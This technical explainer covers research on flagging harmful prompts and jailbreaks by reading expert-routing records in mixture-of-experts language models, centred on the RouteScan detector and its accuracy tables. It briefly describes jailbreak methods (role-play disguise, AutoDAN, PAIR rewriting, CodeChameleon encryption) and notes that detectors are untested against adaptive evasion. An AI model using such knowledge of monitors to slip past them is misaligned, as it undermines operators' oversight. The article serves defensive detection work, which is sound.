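# Detecting harmful prompts and jailbreaks from expert routing in mixture-of-experts language models

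## What is expert routing, and what can a detector read from it?

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through a few sub-networks per layer, called experts, instead of one large network that all tokens share. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and selects the top few. Because the selection depends on the text, two prompts generally activate different mixtures of experts, and the model's operator can record which ones. A routing detector is a classifier that uses this record to flag prompts that are likely to be harmful.

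Model providers can already screen prompts by having a second model read the text or by training a small classifier on the first model's internal state. The routing record is much cruder, but the model produces it anyway. It is an open question whether the record can do the same job or at least add useful information.

### From a transformer layer to an MoE layer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and revise it through a stack of layers. This vector, passed from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. In gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download, it holds 2,880 numbers per token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

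Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect an earlier "river". The feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. Enlarging that network gives the model more capacity but requires more computation for every token (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*).

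An MoE layer leaves attention alone and replaces the single feed-forward network with a pool of N experts, each a feed-forward network with its own weights. Write h for the token's vector as it enters this part of the layer, and W for a matrix of learned weights with one row per expert. The router computes

z = W h

which gives one raw score per expert, the router logits. It keeps the set S of the k experts with the highest logits, and only those experts run. The layer converts their logits into weights that sum to 1,

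g_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_{j in S} exp(z_j), for each expert i in S,

and outputs the weighted sum

y = Σ_{i in S} g_i E_i(h),

where E_i(h) is the output of expert i. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, use this form for Mixtral 8x7B, and gpt-oss-20b follows it too. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, write down a variant that normalises over all N experts before selecting. The variant changes the weights but not the selection, since normalising keeps the scores in the same order.

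The MoE layer then adds its output y to the residual stream, just as a dense layer does. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) confirms this numerically on two MoE models. Classifiers that read the residual stream therefore need no redesign for MoE models.

Developers build models this way to reduce the computation needed for each token. Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token. Expert pools have grown quickly. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 experts per layer for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2. The table below compares Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b with K2's successor, K3, whose figures come from its model card, *Kimi K3*. Moonshot AI released K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in November, as Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

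| Model | MoE layers | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Width of residual stream | Layer–expert pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 4,096 | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 2,880 | 768 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 896 | 16 | 7,168 | 82,432 |

A detection result from Mixtral may not apply to K3, because their routers choose among very different numbers of expert combinations. At each layer, Mixtral's router has only 28 possible pairs, gpt-oss-20b's has 35,960 possible sets of four, and K3's has more than 10^33 possible sets of sixteen.

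Newer models also depart from the basic formula. *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how K3's router squashes each logit into a score between 0 and 1, adds a correction specific to each expert, and selects the 16 experts with the highest sums. The router then computes the weights from the uncorrected scores. Because of the correction, the selected experts are not always the ones with the highest logits, and anyone who logs "router scores" from such a model has to specify which scores they mean. K3 also has two shared experts that process every token and so carry no routing information. K3 and another recent model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), combine the outputs of earlier layers with learned weights instead of a plain sum, so the term "residual stream" fits them more loosely.

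Training usually pushes the router to use the experts evenly, so that no single expert becomes a bottleneck. Over a large and varied body of text, each expert should therefore process a roughly equal share of the tokens. A detector has to rely on how the routing of a single prompt differs from that average.

### Four levels of routing data

A detector can tap this process at four points, which differ in how much they preserve.

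Router logits carry the most information. They include the scores of all experts, selected or not, for every token at every layer. For gpt-oss-20b, that makes 24 × 32 = 768 numbers per token, or 153,600 for a 200-token prompt. A routing trace keeps only the selected experts, which comes to 19,200 entries for the same prompt. An expert-load vector discards token order and keeps the share of the prompt's tokens that each expert received in each layer. For gpt-oss-20b, it has 768 entries regardless of prompt length. Hardware signals carry the least information. They are measurements of processor activity from which an observer can estimate the load vector without access to the model's software.

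The following example, with invented logits, shows what information each step discards. The prompt "how do locks work" passes through a single layer with four experts and top-2 routing, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| how | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1 and 3 |
| do | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1 and 3 |
| locks | −0.5 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2 and 4 |
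| work | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2 and 3 |

The sixteen numbers are the router logits, and the last column is the routing trace. (For "how", the formula above gives expert 1 a weight of 0.73 and expert 3 a weight of 0.27.) To get the expert-load vector, count how often each expert appears in the last column: twice for expert 1, twice for expert 2, three times for expert 3 and once for expert 4. The counts add up to eight, as they must with four tokens and two selections each. Dividing by the number of tokens gives

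(0.50, 0.50, 0.75, 0.25).

*ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) instead divide by the total number of selections, so that the entries for each layer sum to 1. When every layer selects the same number of experts, the two versions differ only by a constant factor.

In the row for "work", expert 4 missed selection by 0.1. The logits preserve that near miss, but the trace would be the same if expert 4 had scored far below the others. The load vector loses more information, including which experts process a token together. The trace (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 4) gives the same load vector as the table, even though experts 1 and 2 never process a token together in the table. The load vector also loses the order of the tokens, but this may matter less than one would expect. Attention has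 already mixed context into each token's vector before it reaches the router, so the experts selected for "locks" depend partly on the words before it.

Collecting the three software records takes little code. Siddiky recorded the selections in each of Mixtral's 32 layers by attaching hooks to the routers. Hooks are short functions that copy a value while the model runs. Siddiky then tallied the selections for each prompt in a 32-by-8 table.

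The hardware route works because a graphics processor (GPU) runs each expert's computation as many parallel threads, and an expert with more tokens needs more threads. Lv and colleagues checked this on OLMoE, a small open MoE model, by logging tokens per expert in software and threads per expert with a profiling tool. All 4,923 measurements fell along a straight line, so at least in that set-up, thread counts give nearly the same information as the load vector.

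### What counts as harmful, and how to score a detector

Lv and colleagues sort prompts into three classes. A harmful prompt directly requests content that the provider's policy forbids, such as malicious software or disinformation. A jailbreak prompt disguises a harmful request, for instance inside a role-play, to get past the model's safety training. All other prompts are harmless. The label depends on the policy, so two providers could label the same question about opening locks differently. A harmful prompt keeps its label even if the model refuses it.

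A detector needs a classifier to decide from a record whether a prompt is harmful, and the simplest common choice is a linear classifier. It multiplies each number in its input by a learned weight, adds up the products, and flags the prompt if the sum exceeds a threshold. Developers fit the weights on prompts already labeled harmful or harmless. Researchers call a linear classifier a linear probe when its input is a model's internal state. A residual-stream probe is a small classifier, often linear, that reads the residual stream. A routing detector can apply the same arithmetic to an expert-load vector, so the two differ mainly in their input.

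The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

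The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a provider has to pick one to use the detector. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the detector wrongly flags at a given threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example catches both harmful prompts but flags one of the three harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm but misses one of the harmful prompts. In practice, the tolerable false-positive rate is very low because most traffic is harmless. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about ten false alarms for every harmful prompt.

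### The appeal of the idea, and three doubts

Routing is appealing as a signal largely because it takes little extra computation to collect. The model must compute the router's scores to run, and serving software often also counts the tokens per expert to send them to the right processor. Li and colleagues describe such a count in their implementation of K3, and the reference code that Moonshot AI published for the model also contains one. These counts cover all the tokens in a batch, which may come from several users, so recording the routing for each prompt still takes some extra bookkeeping. That record is complete at the end of prefill, the phase in which the model reads the whole prompt before generating anything, so a provider could stop a request at that point.

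There are doubts about the accuracy, robustness and added value of detectors that read expert routing. Accuracy is in doubt partly because experts don't seem to specialise by topic. Nobody assigns them topics, and Lasy and colleagues found little sign that each expert acquires one. For each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 features (recognisable concepts in the model's internal state) that best predicted its selection, and grouped them by meaning. The 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average, where an expert with a single topic would have one. So there is probably no "weapons expert" to watch, and any signal of harm has to come from a pattern across many experts. Good test scores do not fully resolve this doubt, because they depend on the harmless prompts in the test. Lv and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.91 for their detector, RouteScan, but they made the harmless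 prompts by replacing the harmful keywords, so a detector might do well by responding to vocabulary.

A robust detector keeps working both when conditions change and when someone tries to evade it. A provider may update the model or move it to other hardware, and its users may start asking about different things. An adaptive attacker, who designs inputs to evade a specific detector, is a harder test. Lv and colleagues tested RouteScan on kinds of jailbreak that were absent from its training data, which is useful evidence, but none of those jailbreaks were designed to evade the detector.

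The doubt about added value follows from the router formula. A linear classifier with weights v on the router logits computes v · (W h), which equals (Wᵀv) · h, a linear probe on h. So for one token at one layer, the best linear probe on the router's input must do at least as well as the best linear detector on the logits. In gpt-oss-20b, the router reduces the 2,880 numbers in h to 32 logits. The trace and the load vector contain even less information than the logits.

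Routing can still have advantages over a probe. With limited training data, a classifier on 2,880 input features can overfit where one on 32 does not, and a routing record can span every layer while a probe may read only one. Whether routing or a probe detects better has to be measured, and Lv and colleagues did not compare against a residual-stream probe.

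## Do harmful prompts activate different experts from harmless ones?

On average, harmful prompts activate slightly different experts from harmless ones, but both activate most experts at similar rates. The kind of task, the meaning of the words and the phrasing affect routing more than harmfulness does, so a detector has to separate the effect of harmfulness from these larger effects.

### A small comparison in Mixtral

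Siddiky ran 10 harmful and 10 harmless prompts through Mixtral 8x7B, which has 256 layer–expert pairs (32 layers with 8 experts each). A pair's score for a prompt is its entry in the expert-load vector, scaled so that the scores in each layer sum to 1. Each prompt therefore has a total routing mass of 32.

Siddiky averaged the scores within each group, ranked the pairs from highest to lowest, and counted how many it took to cover 80% of the mass. The harmful group needed 174 pairs and the harmless group 176, compared with 205 under perfectly even routing. The top five pairs held a mass of 1.283 (about 4.0% of the total) in the harmful group and 1.226 (about 3.8%) in the harmless group.

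By these figures, harmful prompts concentrate on slightly fewer experts than harmless ones. But calculating the same statistics for each prompt separately and then averaging them reverses the order.

| Statistic | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs covering 80% of mass, scores averaged first | 174 | 176 |
| Pairs covering 80% of mass, each prompt separately | 154.3 | 151.1 |
| Mass of top five pairs, scores averaged first | 1.283 | 1.226 |
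| Mass of top five pairs, each prompt separately | 1.543 | 1.647 |

Averaging first makes routing look more even, because differences in which experts the prompts activate partly cancel out. The reversal could mean that the harmful prompts resembled one another more than the harmless ones did. It could also be due to chance, since each group had only ten prompts.

Concentration cannot show whether the two groups of prompts use different experts, since they could concentrate equally on entirely different ones. Siddiky therefore compared the groups' average scores for each pair and treated a gap of less than 0.05 as no difference. Of the 256 pairs, 216 showed no difference, 18 scored higher for harmful prompts, and 22 scored higher for harmless ones.

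Twenty prompts are too few to tell whether those 40 pairs reflect a real difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose an expert's score varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.08. The gap between two averages of ten prompts then has a standard deviation of 0.08 × √(2/10), or about 0.036, and about 16% of pairs, or 41 of the 256, would show a gap of at least 0.05 by chance. If the standard deviation of the scores were only 0.05, six or seven pairs would. Shuffling the "harmful" and "harmless" labels many times and recounting would show how many pairs to expect by chance, but Siddiky reports no such test and chose the threshold after looking at the scores.

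Routing was most selective in layers 8 to 15. Siddiky measured this with the effective number of experts, which is 8 when a layer uses all its experts equally and 1 when it uses only one. The lowest values were 6.0 for the harmful group and 6.2 for the harmless group, so even the most selective layers used most of their experts. In the last eight layers, routing was spread slightly more evenly across experts for harmful prompts (average 7.1) than for harmless ones (average 6.8).

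*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) made a larger comparison, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. In gpt-oss-20b, activation differed little between the two sets for most experts but strongly for a few. In Mixtral, the differences were spread more widely across experts.

### Task, meaning and phrasing

Routing varies much more between kinds of task. In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Avinash (2026) ran 80 prompts through OLMoE, 20 each for coding, mathematics, story-writing and factual questions. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so each prompt yields a vector of 1,024 expert loads, which Avinash calls a routing signature. Avinash compared two signatures by calculating their cosine similarity in each layer and taking the average. The result is 1 if two prompts use the experts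 in the same proportions and 0 if they have no expert in common.

Two prompts from the same task category had an average routing similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for two from different categories. Load balancing alone would make the routing of any two prompts somewhat similar, so Avinash also simulated random routing with the same overall totals in each layer. The simulated similarity fell between the two observed values, so routing is more similar within a category, and less similar across categories, than load balancing alone would make it.

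A linear classifier trained on the signatures put 92.5% of held-out prompts in the right category, compared with 25% for guessing. This is good evidence that expert-load vectors carry information about the task, though it comes from one small model and one small set of prompts. The traces also covered the 32 tokens that OLMoE generated after each prompt, so part of the signal may come from the answers, which a detector running at the end of prefill would not have.

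Topic complicates detection because many harmful prompts are about weapons, drugs or hacking, and their routing may differ from that of everyday questions for that reason alone. Matched pairs remove most of this difference by comparing a harmful prompt with a harmless rewrite that keeps its structure and, as far as possible, its topic, although a few words still change. On a small hand-written set of such pairs, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, measured an average routing divergence of 0.10 within pairs (0 means identical routing), compared with 0.24 between random harmful prompts and 0.23 between random harmless ones.

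Routing also depends on the meaning of individual words. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested six models, four of them with more than 100 billion parameters. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. In some pairs the word has the same sense in both sentences, and in others it has different senses, such as "carry" in carrying camping gear and in sound carrying over water. For each pair, they counted the experts that both uses of the word were routed to.

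Some overlap occurs by chance. If a layer selects k of its N experts at random, two selections share k²/N experts on average. With o shared experts, the corrected score is

(o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N),

which is 0 at chance level and 1 when the selections are identical. DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so the chance overlap is 0.25. Two words that share five experts score 4.75/7.75, or 0.61.

In all six models, the overlap was higher when the word had the same sense in both sentences. A second experiment replaced the word and kept the rest of the sentence fixed. Routing changed less when the substitute preserved the meaning, such as "splendid" for "glorious", than when it altered the meaning, such as "notable". Both effects were statistically clear but small, a few hundredths on the corrected scale. They were strongest in the middle layers and generally larger in bigger models. Because the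 task was to define the word in its context, the word's meaning probably affected routing more than it would in ordinary text.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, suggest how routing can follow meaning more closely than spelling. Any part of the token's vector h that is orthogonal to every row of the router's matrix W has no effect on the scores, so in gpt-oss-20b at most 32 independent directions out of 2,880 can influence the selection. They split the residual stream into the part that affects the router and the part that does not, and tested what information each contains. In all six models they studied, the language of the text, the identity of the token and its position were mostly in the part that does not affect the router. This was clearest in the middle layers.

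A single expert selection still gives little information about a token, because each expert receives many unrelated kinds of token. A token's path through several layers is far more specific. Ye and colleagues grouped tokens in gpt-oss-20b that had the same top-scoring expert at every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words with nearly the same meaning. This is a reason to give a detector routing traces rather than expert-load vectors, which do not preserve these paths.

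A prompt's phrasing also affects which experts it activates. In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that some experts respond mainly to question words such as "what" and "how", and others to specialised vocabulary such as "treaty". Jiang and colleagues had earlier found that Mixtral's routing followed syntax more than subject matter. So if most of the harmful prompts in a test are "how do I" questions and most of the harmless ones are instructions, their routing will probably differ whether or not harmfulness affects it.

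### Geometry or expertise?

Task, meaning and phrasing all affect the hidden state, which is the vector h that enters the router. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that similarity between hidden states is enough to explain similarity in expert use. The router only multiplies h by W, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar logits:

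‖W h₁ − W h₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖.

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter bound, based on the directions in which real hidden states vary most, and their measurements on five models agree with it. But two very different hidden states can still produce the same logits if W maps the difference between them to zero.

If this account is right, harmful intent changes routing only to the extent that it moves the hidden state in directions that affect the router's scores. A model could therefore represent harmful intent clearly in its residual stream even if that intent has little effect on its routing.

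Wang and colleagues also found patterns that are hard to explain if experts specialize by subject. They took solutions that various models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran them through three MoE models. Solutions to the same question written by different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same overlap as between one model's solutions to different questions.

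Wang and colleagues also found that a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts in the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b during prefill. The routing diverged only as the model generated its answer to the question, so this finding matters more than the previous one for a detector that runs at the end of prefill. They then removed all but 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, keeping those that a single unrelated paragraph had activated most. The model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics.

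They suspect this happens because gpt-oss-20b begins its answers in a fixed format, so its last layers may be preparing the same opening tokens whatever the prompt. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which does not write out its reasoning before answering, showed no comparable effect. In OLMoE, Avinash found that task categories separated best in the deeper layers, around layer 13 of 16. The most useful layers for detection therefore probably differ between models, and results from gpt-oss-20b's last layers may generalize poorly.

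However, "myth" may be too strong a word. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found a clear division of labour among the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B by measuring what each contributes to a layer's output instead of how often the router selects it. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of three layers. This tool breaks a model's internal vectors into many mostly interpretable features. Each layer's output is a weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, so they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each feature.

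At layer 30, one expert mainly drove features related to Java programming, which made up 87% of the features sampled for that expert, compared with 2% for the other experts. A second expert mainly drove features related to front-end web code, a third geometry, and a fourth arithmetic and polynomials. This is compatible with the geometric account, because hidden states for Java code presumably lie close together. It can also be consistent with Lasy and colleagues' finding that the features that predict an expert's selection have many different meanings, because an expert can receive a mixed set of tokens and still make its main contribution on one subject.

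Even experts this specialised would not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones on the same topic. Some expert labels in Qwen3's layer 30 concern cybersecurity, but a student's question about how firewalls work would probably activate the same experts as an attacker's request.

The results also show a weakness in counting selections, because an expert-load vector counts all eight selected experts equally, including those that contributed almost nothing to the features that matter. At layer 30, the expert with the highest router weight for a token held 23% of the total weight on average, while the largest contributor to an active feature supplied 51% of the experts' positive contributions to it.

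### How small differences can add up

Small average differences can still permit detection, because a classifier can combine many of them. Suppose one routing feature, such as an expert's share of the tokens, is higher for harmful prompts by 0.1 standard deviations. On its own it gives an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. Now take 400 such features, assume that they vary independently, and add them up, reversing the sign of any that are lower for harmful prompts. In units of one feature's standard deviation, the gap between the class averages grows to 400 × 0.1 = 40. The standard deviation of the sum grows only to √400 = 20, because independent fluctuations partly cancel. The separation is therefore

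40 / 20 = 0.1 × √400 = 2 standard deviations.

If the sums are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Lv and colleagues saw something similar in the data for RouteScan. Their matched pairs overlapped heavily in a two-dimensional map made without labels, but a linear direction fitted with labels separated the classes with an F1 score of 0.892 (F1 combines missed prompts and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Four hundred small differences would add up in the same way whether they came from vocabulary or from harmful intent.

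Real routing features are also correlated, because the shares within a layer must sum to a constant and neighbouring layers process closely related vectors. If every pair of the 400 features had a correlation of 0.01 (after the sign changes), the standard deviation of the sum would rise from 20 to about 45 and the AUROC would fall to 0.74. At a correlation of 0.05, the AUROC would be 0.62. A trained classifier can subtract some kinds of shared variation, but not variation in the same direction as the difference between the classes.

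Finally, the calculation assumes that the developer already knows which way each feature leans. A real classifier has to learn this from labeled prompts. Suppose it weights each of the 400 independent features by the gap between the class averages in its training data, with n prompts per class. The expected separation is then roughly

2 / √(1 + 2/(n × 0.1²)).

This gives an AUROC of about 0.90 with 1,000 prompts per class, 0.84 with 200, and 0.62 with 10. If Mixtral's routing contained a signal like this, a study the size of Siddiky's would probably have missed most of it.

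## How does a routing detector work, and how accurate is it?

Lv and colleagues' detector, RouteScan, uses little more than expert loads and a linear classifier. Its AUROC ranges from 0.919 to 0.999 on collections of harmful prompts not in its training data. Its yes-or-no decisions are less reliable. In one test, with its fixed threshold, it caught every harmful prompt but also flagged more than a fifth of the harmless ones.

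Lv and colleagues designed RouteScan for a regulator who wants to know whether a model is receiving harmful requests, when the provider does not want to hand over its users' prompts. The provider releases only measurements of GPU activity for each prompt. The regulator then scores them with a classifier trained on measurements from prompts with known labels. (The measurements still reveal something about the prompts, which is a separate problem.)

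### From thread counts to features

RouteScan estimates each expert's load from the number of GPU threads that its computation launches during prefill. A straight line fits the 4,923 measurements on OLMoE very well, but they fall on only 23 distinct points, so the fit covers a limited set of workloads.

Let n_{l,e} be the load of expert e in layer l. RouteScan divides it by the total for the layer,

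p_{l,e} = n_{l,e} / Σ_{e'} n_{l,e'},

which gives an expert-load vector whose entries sum to 1 in each layer.

RouteScan then adds four statistics per layer, which describe the shape of the distribution regardless of which experts are involved. With E_l experts in the layer and entropy H = −Σ_e p_{l,e} ln p_{l,e}, they are

- activation coverage: v_act = (number of experts with any load) / E_l
- effective activation rate: v_eff = exp(H) / E_l
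- coverage gap: v_act − v_eff
- coverage concentration: 1 − v_eff / (v_act + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The quantity exp(H) is the effective expert count, which works like Siddiky's effective number of experts.

Take a layer with eight experts and top-2 routing, and a prompt of eight tokens. Suppose the experts receive 8, 4, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0 tokens. The four active experts have shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so

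coverage = 4/8 = 0.50

H = 0.5 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 4 + 2 × 0.125 ln 8 = 1.213

effective count = exp(1.213) = 3.36

effective rate = 3.36/8 = 0.42

gap = 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08

concentration = 1 − 0.42/0.50 = 0.16.

If the four active experts had received four tokens each, the effective count would be 4 and the last two statistics would be zero.

Coverage and entropy give a linear classifier features it cannot compute from the loads, but the gap does not, because it is the difference between two numbers the classifier already has. Coverage also depends on prompt length, even though RouteScan normalises the loads. If gpt-oss-20b selected 4 of its 32 experts at random for each token, a 10-token prompt would reach about 74% of the experts in a layer, and a 50-token prompt more than 99%.

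The complete list has 864 features for gpt-oss-20b (24 × 32 = 768 loads and 4 × 24 = 96 statistics) and 1,088 for OLMoE (16 × 64 = 1,024 loads and 4 × 16 = 64 statistics).

### Choosing and weighting the features

Some of these features separate harmful from harmless prompts in only one dataset, for instance because an expert responds to a phrase that the dataset's creators used often. RouteScan tries to remove such features before it trains the classifier. Lv and colleagues call each training dataset a source, and they give feature j the score

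ρ_j = M_disc(j) × M_cons(j) × M_prior(j).

M_disc is high if the feature separates the classes on its own and by a similar amount in every source. M_cons is high if the difference keeps the same sign across sources and across random resamples of the data. M_prior slightly lowers the scores of features from late layers, which may be more specific to a source, and of features that depend mainly on borderline harmful prompts. Because the factors multiply, one low factor is enough to give a feature a low score. Lv and colleagues describe the factors in words but give no formulas, so another team could copy the approach but not reproduce the exact selection.

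RouteScan next decides how many features to keep. It sets negative scores to zero and divides by the highest score, which gives ρ̃_j, and then divides by the sum of these values to get shares π_j. The spread of the shares is

δ = exp(H(π)) / (number of features with a positive score).

A larger δ means that more features carry part of the signal, so RouteScan keeps more of them. It converts δ into a target share q and keeps the highest-scoring features until their shares add up to at least q. Each feature it keeps gets the weight

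w_j = η + (1 − η) ρ̃_j^κ,

where η sets a minimum weight and κ controls how quickly the weight falls with the score.

With four features that score 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the shares are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and δ is 0.78. If that gave a target of 0.9, RouteScan would keep the first three, whose shares add up to 0.95. With η = 0.2 and κ = 1, their weights would be 1, 0.68 and 0.44. (The target, η and κ are invented for this example.)

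An adjustable cut-off makes sense because the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is spread more widely in some models than in others. Without a system prompt, the entropy of the differences that Marbut and colleagues measured was 2.20 in gpt-oss-20b, 2.80 in OLMoE and 3.15 in Mixtral. A fixed number of features could be too many for gpt-oss-20b and too few for Mixtral.

### From a score to a decision

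RouteScan rescales each remaining feature by its largest absolute value in the training data and multiplies it by w_j. It also applies a fixed weight that makes the expert loads count for more than the layer statistics. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, then learns the coefficients θ and the constant c in

s = θ · φ(R) + c,

where R is the original list of features and φ(R) the rescaled one.

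The weights w_j matter because RouteScan's regression penalises the squares of the coefficients. A feature with half the weight needs twice the coefficient to have the same effect, which makes its penalty four times as large. Without this penalty, the weights would make no difference, because the classifier could cancel them with larger coefficients.

The size of the penalty depends on how well a trial classifier separates the classes. Let μ_0 be the average score of the harmless validation prompts, and μ_P the average for each type P of harmful prompt, such as direct requests or jailbreaks. RouteScan computes

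Δ = min_P (μ_P − μ_0)

r = (max_P μ_P − min_P μ_P) / (|Δ| + ε).

It weakens the penalty when Δ is large and strengthens it when r is large. If harmless prompts average −1, direct requests 2 and jailbreaks 5, then Δ = 3 and r = 1. Jailbreaks are then much easier to separate from harmless prompts than direct requests are, and a stronger penalty makes it harder for the classifier to rely on quirks found only in jailbreaks.

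The last step is Platt calibration, which converts the score into an estimated probability of harm:

p̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a s + b))).

RouteScan fits a and b on validation prompts from the training sources and flags a prompt when p̂ reaches 0.5. Calibration moves the point at which the detector starts flagging, but if a is positive, it keeps prompts in the same order and so doesn't change the AUROC.

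### Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets

Lv and colleagues tested RouteScan on gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE, running each model on both RTX A6000 and RTX 5880 GPUs. They held out one dataset of harmful prompts at a time, trained and calibrated the detector on the others, and tested it on the held-out one. The harmless prompts were rewrites of the harmful ones with the harmful words replaced. All variants of a prompt stayed on the same side of the split, so the detector could not score well by memorising a variant of a test prompt.

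The table gives the range over the eight combinations of model and GPU.

| Held-out dataset | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.964–0.999 | 0.925–0.985 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.967–0.986 | 0.898–0.955 |
| CatHarmfulQA | 0.919–0.982 | 0.846–0.925 |
| HarmBench | 0.981–0.993 | 0.888–0.945 |

CatHarmfulQA was the hardest dataset for seven of the eight combinations, and OLMoE on the A6000 had the lowest result. For the same model and dataset, AUROC differed by at most 0.025 between the two GPU types. These are strong results for a record without text or token order, although matched pairs still differ in vocabulary.

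HarmBench has some of the highest AUROCs in the table but not the highest accuracies. To see why, it helps to separate missed harmful prompts from false alarms. Lv and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but not these two rates, which can be recovered if the classes are the same size, as matched pairs suggest. With e for the overall error rate (1 minus accuracy), the share of harmful prompts caught is

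c = e × F1 / (1 − F1)

and the false-positive rate is 2e − (1 − c). For DeepSeek-V2-Lite on the A6000, this gives the following results.

| Held-out dataset | AUROC | Accuracy | Harmful prompts missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.998 | 0.955 | 9% | under 1% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.976 | 0.898 | 17% | 4% |
| CatHarmfulQA | 0.980 | 0.913 | 13% | 4% |
| HarmBench | 0.987 | 0.888 | 0% | 23% |

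The threshold is too high for AdvBench, where nearly all the errors are missed harmful prompts, and too low for HarmBench, where all the errors are false alarms.

This can happen because the AUROC depends only on how prompts rank against others in the same test set. Suppose harmless prompts in the training sources score 0 on average and harmful ones 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2 then misclassifies 2.3% of each class, and the AUROC is 0.998. Now suppose every prompt in a new dataset scores 1.5 points higher, perhaps because its phrasing activates different experts. The order of the prompts is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.998. But 31% of the harmless prompts now exceed the threshold, and accuracy falls to about 85%. A downward shift of the same size would instead cause the detector to miss harmful prompts.

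We should expect shifts like this if the kind of task and the phrasing affect routing more than harmfulness does. A provider could correct for them by recalibrating on labeled prompts from its own traffic. Lv and colleagues deliberately did not recalibrate on the held-out data, so their accuracies apply when no such labels are available.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar jailbreaks

In a second set of tests, Lv and colleagues checked whether RouteScan can recognise a kind of jailbreak absent from its training data. They trained it on direct harmful requests, harmless rewrites, and jailbreaks from AutoDAN, an automatic jailbreak generator, keeping only the AutoDAN prompts that got an unsafe answer. They then tested it on jailbreaks from PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request, and CodeChameleon, which disguises the request with a form of encryption. The tests covered Qwen1.5-MoE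 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on both GPU types, with requests from AdvBench or StrongREJECT.

The AUROC was at least 0.9999 in every test on the familiar AutoDAN jailbreaks, and ranged from 0.954 to 1.000 on the two unfamiliar kinds. Accuracy on the unfamiliar jailbreaks was above 0.965 in half of the 16 results, but the lowest was 0.847. Some of this success may come from the detector recognising disguises in general, since the harmless test prompts had none.

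Accuracy was lowest for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on the A6000 with StrongREJECT requests. That detector's results on all three kinds of jailbreak help explain why.

| Jailbreak method | AUROC | Accuracy | Jailbreaks missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (in training) | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0% | 16% |
| CodeChameleon | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0% | 16% |
| PAIR | 0.954 | 0.847 | 15% | 16% |

The last two columns are again calculated from accuracy and F1, assuming the classes are the same size. For AutoDAN and CodeChameleon, the detector ranks prompts almost perfectly, but its threshold is too low. A higher threshold would remove nearly all the errors.

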